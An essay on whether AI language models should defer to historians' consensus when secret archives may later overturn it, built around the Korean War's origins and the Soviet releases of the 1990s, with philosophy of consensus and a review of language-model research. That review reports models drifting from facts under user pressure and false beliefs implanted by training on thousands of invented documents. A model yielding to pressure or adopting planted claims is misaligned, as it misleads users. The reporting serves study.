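# Should AI models defer to historians' consensus when archives may later overturn it?

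## The question, and how a model comes to hold a view of the past

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns about the past from written sources such as textbooks, newspapers, government statements and the work of historians. Governments keep many of their records secret for decades, and when an archive opens, historians sometimes find that a version of events nearly everyone accepted was wrong. Deferring to historians means adopting a view because they hold it, not because of one's own reading of the evidence. Should a model do that, even though records that are still secret may prove them wrong?

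Suppose someone had built a language model in 1985 from everything then in print and asked it who started the Korean War. North Korean troops attacked across the 38th parallel, the line that divided the peninsula, on 25 June 1950. The most common answer in the model's training text would have been President Truman's, that Moscow was behind the attack. James Matray (2002), in *Introduction*, an overview of the scholarship for the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, writes that few people at the time doubted it. The newest books explained the war differently. In 1981 the historian Bruce Cumings published the first volume of *The Origins of the Korean War*, which traced the fighting to a civil and revolutionary conflict inside Korea from 1945 on. Over the following years it became fashionable to leave Moscow out of the story. Nobody could check these accounts because Chinese and Soviet archives were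 still "locked tight", as the historian William Stueck put it in an essay for the National Archives. Kathryn Weathersby, in *The Korean War Revisited*, describes some of the most basic questions about the war as unanswerable in those years.

Some of the files were released in the 1990s. They showed that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had repeatedly asked Stalin for permission to invade, and that Stalin refused throughout 1949 but gave in by April 1950. Before their release, a model would have overstated Moscow's role if it repeated the most common view in its training text, and understated it if it followed the then-latest scholarship.

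There are three questions: what a model should say while the files are closed, what it should say once they have opened, and how sure it should sound in each case. The second is hard because most of what people have written about an event may predate the release. The 1985 model could have named North Korea as the attacker with a fair amount of confidence and added that no outsider had seen the orders. It should not have sounded as sure about what the orders said as about who attacked. Aviezer Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, treats historical claims as inferences that the evidence makes more or less probable, and on that view a belief can be reasonable in 1985 and still be false.

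### Whose account?

A historiographic consensus is broad agreement, among the historians who study a matter, about what happened or why. An official account is the version that a government asserts, teaches or protects by law. People often confuse the two, and accounts of how the Korean War began show why they shouldn't. South Korean schoolbooks, according to the review article *Narratives of the origins of the Korean war*, still present an attack that the Soviet Union planned and directed. North Korean histories call the same attack a counterattack. Chinese textbooks describe the war as breaking out and name no attacker. Most historians since the 1990s have held a different view. Matray reports a new consensus on an "international civil war", in which the Soviet Union made the attack possible but did not originate it. All of these versions are in print and can end up in a model's training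 text.

Minority scholarship is research by qualified historians who reject the consensus because of the evidence. This definition excludes much dissent, including that of I. F. Stone, a journalist who argued as early as 1952 that the invasion of South Korea could not have surprised Washington. Cumings's 1981 work is a clearer example of minority scholarship, though his position was not a minority one for long.

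An archival release is the opening of records that researchers could not read before. Until then, the records are closed evidence. A release can be small. According to The Korea Times (2007), South Korea's president Kim Young-sam received 216 classified Soviet documents when he visited Moscow in June 1994, and scholars in several countries then studied them.

Newly opened files reversed a scholarly trend on Korea. On Katyn, the official account was false. For almost half a century, the Soviet government blamed Germany for killing thousands of Polish prisoners in 1940, and it admitted only in 1990 that its own secret police had shot them. In August 1964, the Johnson administration reported a second North Vietnamese attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Secret intercepts released four decades later confirmed that this attack never took place.

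### What an archive can settle

Answering "Who started it?" involves several claims. An event claim is about what happened, such as which army crossed the line and when. A responsibility claim is about who decided or gave the order. A motive claim is about why. Files can provide evidence about all three, but better evidence about some than others.

For Korea, the event claim is the best supported, and the Korea Times article goes as far as saying there is "no doubt" that the North began the war. The claim about responsibility is fairly well supported too. Stueck (2002), in *Revisionism and the Korean War*, argues that the documents disprove the idea that Kim acted largely on his own. But he adds that Stalin would probably never have thought of the attack himself, nor approved it without Kim's pestering. So even with the telegrams available, explaining who was responsible requires describing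 both men's roles.

Motives are much harder to establish. *Neglected Questions on the “Forgotten War”* treats Stalin's reasons for backing a campaign he had serious doubts about as an open question. It also asks whether anyone can confidently rule out a provocation from the South while so much about South Korean and American aims remains unclear, so uncertainty about motives can make the claim about what happened less certain too. Stueck runs into the same problem with Washington's decision to fight. Secretary of State Dean Acheson attributed it to concern for Japan's security and American prestige, while Cumings attributes it to a plan for the economy of East Asia. Stueck finds documents that lend some support to each explanation. More files would help only so much, because, as Stueck remarks, officials don't always say or write down what they really think.

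An archival release also does not refute a whole school of thought. Forty years after Cumings's first volume, a review essay, *The “Civil War Thesis” and the Myth of Revisionism in the Historiography*, still defended the view that the Korean War had its roots in a civil conflict. That is not unreasonable, because proof that Stalin approved the invasion refutes the claim that Moscow had no part in it but leaves the claim that the war grew out of a Korean civil conflict largely intact. A model that learns "the archives refuted Cumings" has learned too broad a claim.

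### Revision and denial

If accepted accounts can be overturned, people who reject one will say that it will be next. We therefore need a way to tell revision from denial. Tucker's earlier essay, *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, starts from the point that all historians who do research revise. They do so because new evidence turns up, their sense of what is significant shifts, or their values change. The question here concerns revision driven by evidence, in which new material is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival.

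One of Tucker's examples of revision is the exposure of some supposedly medieval Czech poems as forgeries. Tomáš Masaryk, the foremost leader of the Czech national movement, helped to expose them, though they flattered the nation he was trying to build. Denial means rejecting a well-evidenced account by ignoring, distorting or inventing evidence, and Tucker's main example is Holocaust denial. Deniers claim that a Western conspiracy fabricated the remains of the camps, the German bureaucracy's paperwork and the survivors' testimony. No further document could count against their claim, since they would call it another forgery. Tucker concludes that they rank comfort, in this case relief from guilt, above the evidence.

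Whether a claim about the past is denial depends on how the person making it treats evidence, not on the claim's content. Tucker grants that conspiracies happen, and Katyn was one. The Soviet government killed prisoners in secret and fabricated a story about it. A model that learned to treat every departure from the accepted account as denial would have got Katyn wrong for decades in any country where the Soviet version prevailed. Tucker argues that agreement among historians deserves trust roughly when the group is large, varied and free of coercion.

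The word "revisionist" can also mislead. Tucker calls denial "revisionist historiography", whereas historians of the Korean War use "revisionist" for Cumings and his allies, and Stueck says explicitly that he doesn't mean it as an insult. A model learns the word from both kinds of text.

### Where a model's history comes from

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The task does not involve judging whether the text is true. How well the model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the text mentions it. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of related documents and fell when researchers removed those documents and retrained the model.

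How often a claim appears in a model's training data is a poor guide to how much scholarship supports it. A historian may spend ten years in an archive and publish one book, while a government's version of the same event is repeated in schoolbooks, speeches, wire stories and anniversary articles. A careful reader would discount the repetitions because they all go back to one source, but training does this badly, if at all. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model further on tens of thousands of invented documents supporting a false claim. The model usually began to adopt the claim after about 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and it then used the claim in related tasks and mostly defended it when challenged. It made no difference whether the documents had well-known institutions vouching for the claim or nobody identifiable. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge,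 such as a new law of gravity, held up less well. Repetition seems to have the most effect on claims that are plausible either way, such as "Moscow gave the order."

Models are less likely to favour the truth when the errors in their training data are consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment put 59 percent of the probability on the right answer, where copying the frequencies would give 50. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure fell to 48.8 percent, and the preference for the right answer disappeared. Arithmetic in small models is very different from Cold War history, and the models did prefer the truth to one false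 rule of a different design. Still, a state that makes its ministries, newspapers and schools tell the same false story produces consistent errors.

The frequency of a claim in the training data isn't the only thing that shapes a model's view. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting texts lean toward those that resemble newspapers or scientific reports, and hypothesizes that such texts agree more often with the rest of the data. This is only mildly reassuring for history, because official communiqués are also formal and agree with one another.

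Pre-training also fixes the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text ends. A model with a 1985 cutoff has no access to the telegrams. A model's effective knowledge of a subject can stop well before the stated cutoff, though. *Dated Data* (2024) traces this to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use, because a recent copy still contains many old versions of the same documents.

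This is why the time after a release is hard. The closest parallel that researchers have measured comes from medicine. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the verdict of expert reviews had changed, and eight models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The paper's other findings are more telling. Models scored worse on questions from recent years and often cited reviews a decade old, and older reviews appeared most often in the one training corpus open to inspection. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but old findings still have the advantage of having had longer to spread on the web.

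Newer models have a subtler problem. They may know a newer fact but give the older one by default. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models, including recent ones, which province various old addresses were in. Twenty of the models could usually name the new province if the question mentioned the reform. Without that mention, fourteen of those twenty gave the new province as their only answer at most 11 percent of the time. Adding a date to the question restored the right answer, in some models every time. The effect is not always this large. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four open models preferred the older fact in only 4 to 10 percent of the cases where they could produce the newer one. The comparison with history is also imperfect, because the old map was once correct, whereas Moscow never originated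 the Korean War. A user can fix the map question by adding a date, but it is less obvious what to add to a question about 1950 other than a mention of the archives, and a user who knew to mention them would have little need to ask.

A current model can probably draw on plenty of text about Korea written in the thirty years since the Soviet releases. The worry is greater for an obscure event, or for files that opened last year.

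After pre-training, developers train the model further on answers that people or other models have rated as good. This shapes its tone, its caution and how readily it yields to users. For example, *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) found that models which mostly keep to the factual account under neutral questions drift from it when a user pressures them. This training seems less suited to teaching the model history it did not learn in pre-training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites several experiments in which reinforcement learning, a common method at this stage, mainly amplified what the model already did.

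Later training can also correct a model's stated facts without changing its related assumptions. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, could easily change the year a model gives when asked for the date, but the year implied by its choice of verb tense moved to the new target in only one of eight models. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. (Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires.) The model then asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, and it did so even when it no longer gave the inflated number. Similarly, a model might answer correctly that Kim took the initiative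 in starting the Korean War, then write an essay in which Stalin directs events.

Last, many models now search for documents while they answer. This helps with the training cutoff, but the model still has to choose among what it finds. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory sources and found that none consistently favored the reliable one. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes outdated passages leading models to give older information even where they seemed to have learned the newer. When Phan and Nguyen mixed old and new passages, small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time. Five models that had that knowledge did so at most 5 percent of the time, though they also differed from the small models in size or maker. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models favor some kinds of source over others,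 until a less credible source's claim appears more than once. A search on an old controversy will often return the old account several times and the archival finding once.

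## When agreement among historians is evidence

Ten historians who reach the same conclusion may provide much stronger evidence than one, or hardly any stronger, depending on how each of them reached it. Ten web pages that repeat one newspaper story, for example, are only about as strong as the story itself. Philosophers, thinking mostly of natural science, have tried to say when agreement should persuade someone who has not seen the evidence. Tucker (2004) applied the idea to history in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*.

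Agreement among historians is evidence for a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Suppose the historians who study a massacre agree that a certain minister ordered it. The evidence may have led them to agree, in which case they know who gave the order. But they may instead be afraid to say anything else, share a prejudice against the minister, stand to gain from blaming him, or have copied the claim from each other. Their agreement could also be a coincidence. If all of these other explanations are unlikely, shared knowledge is the best one left. Since people can only know things that are true, the minister probably did give the order.

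Most of the difficulty lies in ruling out rival explanations for the agreement. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats the step from "best explanation" to "probably true" as uncontroversial, though he grants that it can go wrong. On his account, if historians agreed out of fear, their claim may still be true, and some of them may have excellent reasons for it, but their agreement adds nothing to those reasons. So a model that discovers that fear produced a consensus should give the consensus no weight, but it has no new reason to believe the opposite.

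### Ruling out the other explanations

Tucker's conditions are that the agreement is uncoerced, the group is large enough and its members are heterogeneous. The first condition excludes agreement produced by fear. Miller gives the example of Soviet biology, where scientists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked the Gulag and so had a reason to endorse it whether or not it was true.

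A large group makes coincidence unlikely and personal ties less important. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey 2025) quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who all agree, but who turn out to be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks hundreds of people spread across places and institutions are usually enough. A handful of specialists may well know the answer, but an outsider can't tell that from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning instead. This is a heavy restriction for history, because on many events only a few people read the languages and have worked through the files.

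Heterogeneity means that the people who agree share nothing, apart from knowledge, that would explain their agreement. It is meant to rule out shared bias and common interest. Tucker compares it to a controlled experiment, in which the members of the test group share only the property under study. His example is evolution, which secular people and believers of many faiths accept. Its creationist opponents are nearly all American Protestants who read the Bible literally, and he thinks their shared bias best explains their dissent.

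Applying that last test to historians requires care. Exiles from a dictatorship share a grievance, but they may also be the only people free to publish what they saw, so a reader who considers only the grievance will dismiss some of the best witnesses.

A shared interest can bias even honest researchers toward the same conclusion. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Experts may also agree in public while disagreeing in private. Miller describes a 1956 report on radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

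Miller thinks Tucker's conditions still aren't sufficient, because people with quite different biases can support the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. Miller finds several unrelated reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients had to keep taking, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

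Tucker answers this kind of objection by arguing that many separate biases would very rarely all favor the same conclusion. Miller replies that this is true only of complete unanimity. If 100 people each have a 0.95 chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.006, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 0.99. Miller seems to be right, because real consensuses nearly always include a few dissenters.

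He proposes three conditions of his own, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. *Social calibration* requires that people mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence. It rules out agreement only in wording. Historians may all write that Moscow was "behind" an attack, for example, when some mean that it ordered the attack, others that it approved it, and others that it merely supplied the weapons.

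*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires that different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This rules out agreement that comes from copying or from a single misleading source. Miller argues that heterogeneity was only a proxy for this condition, since people from different backgrounds tend to use different evidence but sometimes all use the same evidence. The word "apparent" matters for history because the condition covers only evidence available to researchers, so a consensus can meet it and still be wrong about something in a file that nobody has opened.

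*Social diversity* matters because an interested party can shape the evidence. Miller imagines that several kinds of studies all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies then turn out to have paid for every one. The evidence still looks consistent, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes that social diversity is necessary. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that Stegenga thinks rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes assessment looser. Miller's position looks stronger for history, which has few formal rules for weighing a diary against a telegram.

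### Ten historians, one file

Of the rival explanations for agreement among historians, copying is the hardest to detect by counting how many agree. Goldman starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is wrong, so are the followers, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone, and the same is true of people who repeat a rumor.

He then proves the point with probabilities. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Call the claim H, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The likelihood ratio of both beliefs together is

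[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not-H)].

The second bracket contains everything the second expert adds. A blind follower believes H whenever the first expert does, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The same is true of someone who goes along with the first expert 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second expert's agreement is evidence for H only if that expert is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false.

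Suppose ten historians all say that the minister gave the order, and each one's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3. If each worked from separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 3^10, or 59,049. If all ten rely on one released file, the combined ratio is only about 3, because they are all drawing on the same evidence. It may be slightly higher, since ten readers are less likely than one to misread a date or miss a forged signature.

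Turning these ratios into a credence, or degree of belief, requires a starting credence. Suppose it was 0.1 before any historian spoke, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

| Who agrees | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One historian | 3 | 0.25 |
| Ten who all rely on one file | about 3 | about 0.25 |
| Ten in five pairs, each pair sharing an archive | 243 | 0.96 |
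| Ten with separate evidence | 59,049 | 0.9998 |
| Ten with seemingly separate evidence, and a 5 percent chance of a hidden common fault | about 2 | about 0.19 |

To explain the last row, suppose each historian reaches the right answer three times in four, which gives the ratio of 3. Suppose also a 5 percent chance that an unnoticed fault, such as a forged register used by the compilers of all ten archives, would lead all ten historians to blame the minister whether or not he was guilty. The ratio then falls from 59,049 to about 2. Ten historians of this accuracy would seldom be unanimous, even about a true claim, so their unanimity makes the hidden fault more likely. The ratio is higher with better historians, but a 5 percent chance of a common fault keeps it below 20 however many of them agree. If the chance is one in a thousand, the ratio for these ten is about 57. Looking for common faults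 is therefore far more useful than finding an eleventh historian.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. The second expert can reach the belief by an entirely separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or can hear the first expert's reasons, look for flaws in them and find none. Most historians do the latter for at least part of what they write, so their agreement is usually some evidence. But Goldman warns against assuming independence, because the same third person often influences people in one field.

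Some philosophers think Goldman goes too far. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argues that even a copied opinion can count as evidence, since checking that a source is reliable before copying it provides some evidence about the source. That seems correct, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it, because a careful copier is more likely to accept a claim if it is true than if it is false.

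In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett answers Lackey with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by a bird's head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says one chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should still think the two answers about equally likely. In Barnett's view, when someone could have predicted with certainty that a group would agree, the group's shared belief is no stronger evidence than one member's. Similarly, if the first of ten history books and its footnotes were enough to predict the conclusions of the other nine, those nine add very little evidence.

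The same reasoning applies to the witnesses historians rely on. Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, imagines two people who are asked separately to guess the phone number of a restaurant where they have dined. Neither trusts their own memory, yet both give the same seven digits. There are ten million possible numbers, so unless they are playing a joke or both remember some other number, such as their hotel's, the number is almost certainly right. Two poor witnesses can therefore provide good evidence if they are independent and agree on something detailed. Agreement on a yes or no is much weaker evidence, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Historians are also suspicious when two accounts match word for word, because that suggests the witnesses coordinated them.

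### Two invented professions

Suppose 200 historians in a dozen countries agree that a king's brother poisoned him in 1890. They can publish what they like, and they include monarchists, republicans and people who don't care about the family. But they all rely on the papers of the court physician, the only relevant collection to survive.

Tucker's conditions appear to hold. Nobody coerced these historians, there are many of them, and they share no politics or interests. But they lack the varied evidence that Miller requires. The 200 historians have established that the physician's papers contain what the books report and that no one has found signs of forgery. On whether the brother poisoned the king, they have only one witness, the physician, though he may be a good one. If he noted the symptoms each night and kept the chemist's receipt, his papers alone might have a likelihood ratio of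 50. The historians would then be right to believe him, but it would be a mistake to count his papers 200 times, once for each historian.

In the other case, 200 historians in a dictatorship agree that a neighboring country fired first in a border war. They have worked in forty regional archives and cite documents of every kind, but the law punishes anyone who says that the country's own army started it. An outsider would read the same books if the army had fired first, so the likelihood ratio of the historians' agreement is close to 1. The forty archives add little for an outsider who can't read the files freely and sees only what the censor lets through. The historians' agreement keeps most of its value on matters the censor doesn't care about, such as the size of the harvest or the year a bridge opened.

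In the poisoning case, a second collection of papers would make a large difference, while another 200 historians would make almost none. In the border war, more archives won't help outsiders until historians can publish what they find in them. A model that has learned mainly from how often a claim occurs can't tell the cases apart, because both produce many books that agree. To do so, it would need to consider the footnotes in the poisoning case and the country's laws in the border war.

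### Interpretation, disagreement and causes

The claims so far have been simple ones about who did what, but historians also explain and interpret events. Tucker (2004), in *Our Knowledge of the Past*, tries to separate what historians know from how they interpret it. His example is the New Deal, President Roosevelt's program of relief and reform in the 1930s. Two historians may agree on what happened, and on its causes and effects, while one celebrates a more humane country and the other mourns the decline of self-reliance. Their agreement is evidence for their shared account of the events, causes and effects.

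The shared part of historians' accounts probably can't be separated so cleanly from their values. Historians have to decide where an event begins, what to call it and which of its many conditions to mention, and their values affect those decisions. Calling the Korean conflict a "civil war" both describes it and takes a position on it. Tucker could reply that his argument needs only some claims on which values have little influence, and there are plenty of those. Political enemies can agree on a date or a signature. But when historians agree on a label, they may simply share a vocabulary. A model should therefore assess whether agreement is evidence for each claim separately, rather than for a whole narrative.

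In *Historiographic Opinion*, another chapter of the same book, Tucker argues that lasting disagreement among free and varied historians is best explained by a lack of knowledge. These historians have opinions, by which he means hypotheses that the evidence supports no better than competing ones. Skeptics attribute such disputes to the historians' politics. Tucker answers that the skeptics would have to show a statistical correlation between historians' conclusions and their ideology or social position, and that even fairly uniform groups of historians disagree a great deal.

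Treating disagreement among historians as a sign that the evidence is balanced is a useful default, but it can mislead. Miller points out that knowledgeable people may disagree because of personal rivalry or misunderstanding. If three historians have read a newly opened file and thirty have not, their dispute doesn't show that the evidence is balanced. Goldman's formula leads to the same conclusion, since a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Disagreement is a good reason to lower a credence, but not to set it at 0.5.

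Claims about causes are the hardest case. Tucker counts the causes and effects of the New Deal among the things historians can agree on, which seems optimistic, since scholars have long argued over how much it helped the economy recover. No file records what would have happened without the supposed cause, so varied evidence is harder to find. Calibration is also harder, because historians who ask why a war broke out may be asking different questions. One may want to know why it started that year and not the year before, and another why the two sides fought at all. They can give different answers without disagreeing, or mean different things by the same answer.

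Agreement on narrow causal claims can still be fairly good evidence. North Korea invaded only after Stalin dropped his refusal, which is decent evidence that his approval affected the timing, and historians of any political leaning can check that sequence. It doesn't show that his approval was the main cause. There is no similar before-and-after comparison for a broader claim, such as that the division of Korea made war inevitable, and no archive is likely to supply one. If historians came to agree on that claim anyway, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than their agreement about the telegrams.

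## The Korean War: a scholarly trend that Soviet files reversed

Two days after North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, President Truman told Americans that communism had gone beyond subversion and would now use "armed invasion and war". He believed North Korea was Moscow's puppet, and in his memoirs he compared Stalin's actions to Hitler's in the 1930s, according to RealClearHistory's *How Korea Became Divided*, an extract from an essay by Matray. This view changed American policy far beyond Korea. *Soviet Aims in Korea and the Origins of the Korean War, 1945-1950* (Weathersby, 1993) lists among the results a massive rearmament, the defense of Taiwan and of the French in Indochina, and the rearming of West Germany.

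The first historians of the war mostly agreed with Truman. David Dallin wrote in 1961 that Stalin had "planned, prepared and initiated" the attack, and David Rees, whose 1964 book was the standard history for many years, called it a "Soviet war plan". They had no Soviet documents. Robert Slusser noticed in 1977 that Stalin had done little about Korea in the first years after 1945, and took this as an attempt to hide plans for expansion. Since he treated even inactivity as a sign of a plan, it is hard to see what could have counted against the theory.

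A few people disagreed from the start. In 1951 Wilbur Hitchcock argued that Kim Il Sung had attacked before the Soviets were ready. He pointed out that the Soviet delegate was boycotting the United Nations Security Council and couldn't veto its decision to defend South Korea, and that the war brought Moscow several things it didn't want, including a much larger American military. Hitchcock turned out to be right that the plan was Kim's, but wrong that Kim had acted without waiting for Moscow.

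### The turn to civil war

Stueck dates the rise of revisionism on Korea to 1972, when Joyce and Gabriel Kolko published *The Limits of Power*, and its high point to Cumings's two volumes of 1981 and 1990. Revisionists argued that the war was essentially a civil war with Korean roots, and that the United States had joined it to extend American dominance or because it misunderstood what kind of war it was. The Vietnam War probably made these arguments more persuasive. Chen Jian, in an article printed alongside Weathersby's *New Russian Documents on the Korean War*, cites Vietnam, better relations with Beijing and newly declassified files as the background to a more critical view of America's clash with China in Korea. Disillusion with American policy could therefore explain some of the agreement among revisionists, just as fear of Moscow could explain some of the agreement among earlier historians.

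Archives also helped to create the trend. American files on the war began to appear in the mid-1970s, and in 1977 the United States declassified a large collection of papers captured in North Korea. These records covered Washington, Seoul and even village politics in the North, but Moscow's files stayed closed. Historians wrote most about the subjects they had records for. A partial release can mislead by making the governments that have opened their files look more important than the ones that haven't.

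Cumings's first volume covered 1945 to 1947. In an interview with Haeyoung Kim, *It's Called a Forgotten War, So People Don't Pay Attention* (2024), he said that by the mid-1980s he had never written about the war's outbreak, although South Korea's military government was already accusing him of blaming the South for it. A model trained in 1985 could have learned about the conflict's origins from his work, but not which side first crossed the 38th parallel.

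The Soviet files later did the most damage to claims in the second volume, from 1990. As Weathersby summarizes it, Cumings thought it was still an open question which side began the fighting on 25 June, and that the North might have been answering a provocation, as its government has always maintained. He called Soviet control over North Korea "flimsy" and argued that Kim could have acted independently of Moscow. He also dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that Stalin would have approved an invasion because he expected the Americans to stay out.

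Matray calls the civil-war interpretation an "emerging consensus" that the Soviet and Chinese documents abruptly ended. The word "emerging" is important because Stueck names eight revisionist authors, far fewer than the hundreds of people Tucker would want before inferring knowledge from agreement, and other specialists never accepted their view of Moscow. As late as 1992, Adam Ulam wrote that the North had certainly attacked with Soviet permission and probably on Soviet orders. The idea that the war had deep Korean roots had much wider support. Even Weathersby, who was not a revisionist, described the conflict in 1993 as a "widely anticipated civil war".

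So in 1990 historians did not agree about Moscow's role, and a model would have had no consensus to defer to. An older view had lost ground, and a newer one was attracting most of the attention. A model that mistook that attention for agreement would have been overconfident even before the Soviet files became available.

### The releases

Weathersby wrote her 1993 paper after the Soviet Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee had opened some of their files. Her most important find was a secret history of the war that Foreign Ministry staff had compiled in 1966, apparently to brief officials discussing aid to North Vietnam. According to this history, Kim "persistently pressed" Stalin and Mao for agreement to unify Korea by force. Stalin finally agreed when Kim visited Moscow in March and April 1950, and Mao gave his support in May. The three-stage plan was to gather troops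 near the parallel, appeal to the South for peaceful unification, and attack once the South refused. The planners expected to finish most of the fighting in 22 to 27 days.

Weathersby trusted the document because it contradicted what the Soviet government had always said in public, and she reasoned that officials were unlikely to do that unless the telegrams they cited supported them. This is a good argument against the theory that Kim acted alone, since Soviet officials had no reason to invent their own government's complicity. It is weaker against the theory that Stalin pushed Kim into the war, because officials who wanted to blame Kim would have stressed his eagerness whether or not the war was his idea. The document criticizes Kim for neglecting peaceful unification, which Weathersby reads as a way of blaming him for the American intervention that followed.

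Telegrams from 1949 and early 1950 were better evidence on that point because they were written before anything had gone wrong. Some were in the collection that Russian president Boris Yeltsin gave to South Korea in June 1994. Weathersby translated several for the spring 1995 issue of the *Bulletin* of the Cold War International History Project, a research program in Washington. Russia then released nearly all the high-level papers on the war that its Presidential Archive had declassified, about 1,200 pages. In Russia, a BBC documentary team also found the Soviet ambassador's report on the first two days of fighting.

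China also released documents and allowed interviews, and its documents sometimes conflicted with Russia's. In a telegram of 2 October 1950 that Beijing published, Mao tells Stalin that China has decided to send troops to Korea. In the Russian archive's message of the same date, he hesitates. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* quotes the scholar Alexandre Mansourov, who thought it highly unlikely that the Russian cables were "elaborate fakes". He suspected that the published Chinese text was inaccurate, misdated or never sent. The disagreement concerns China's entry into the war, not the war's outbreak, but anyone relying on one government's release would not have known about it.

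### From Kim's first request to the invasion

Kim proposed an attack when he visited Moscow in March 1949. As Stueck recounts, Stalin objected that his agreement with the Americans on the 38th parallel was still in force, and that breaking it would give them more reason to interfere. In August, Kim suggested seizing only Ongjin, a west coast peninsula with no land link to the rest of the South. The Soviet leadership rejected that too. At a lunch in Pyongyang in January 1950, Kim complained that the South still wasn't attacking, because an attack would have given him an excuse to respond. He also said within the Soviet ambassador's hearing that Mao was his friend and would always help Korea.

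Stalin replied about two weeks later, on 30 January, in his *Telegram from Stalin to Shtykov* (1950), sent to the ambassador, Terenti Shtykov. He wrote that such a large undertaking needed a lot of preparation and must not carry too great a risk, but that he would receive Kim to discuss it. "I am ready to help him in this matter," he added. He also asked for at least 25,000 tons of Korean lead a year. Shtykov reported that Kim was delighted and, apparently to reassure himself, asked again whether this meant that he could see Stalin about it.

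The telegrams of the following weeks also show that Moscow supervised North Korea so closely that it is hard to call its control "flimsy". In February, Kim asked whether he could issue a government bond, form three more infantry divisions and spend the next year's Soviet credit early. Stalin wrote "it is possible" beside all three requests. In March, Kim asked for weapons and equipment worth 120 to 150 million rubles and offered to pay with nine tons of gold, forty tons of silver and 15,000 tons of a mineral containing thorium, which can be used to make atomic bombs.

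Kim spent most of April in the Soviet Union. The released papers contain no record of his talks with Stalin, so historians have had to reconstruct the decision from the 1966 history, memoirs and what Kim said afterward. On 12 May, Kim told Shtykov that he had ordered his chief of staff to prepare the operation and hoped to begin in June. He said he had nothing to ask of Mao because Moscow had met all his requests.

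Kim flew to Beijing the next morning. Mao had already told the North Korean ambassador that only force could unify Korea, and that the Americans would not start a third world war over such a small territory. Those remarks reached Moscow through the ambassador, then Kim, then Shtykov, so the wording may not be exact. Weathersby concludes that Kim secured Mao's approval during the visit but didn't tell him the date of the attack. The North Koreans did not tell Beijing about the operation until 27 June, two days after it began.

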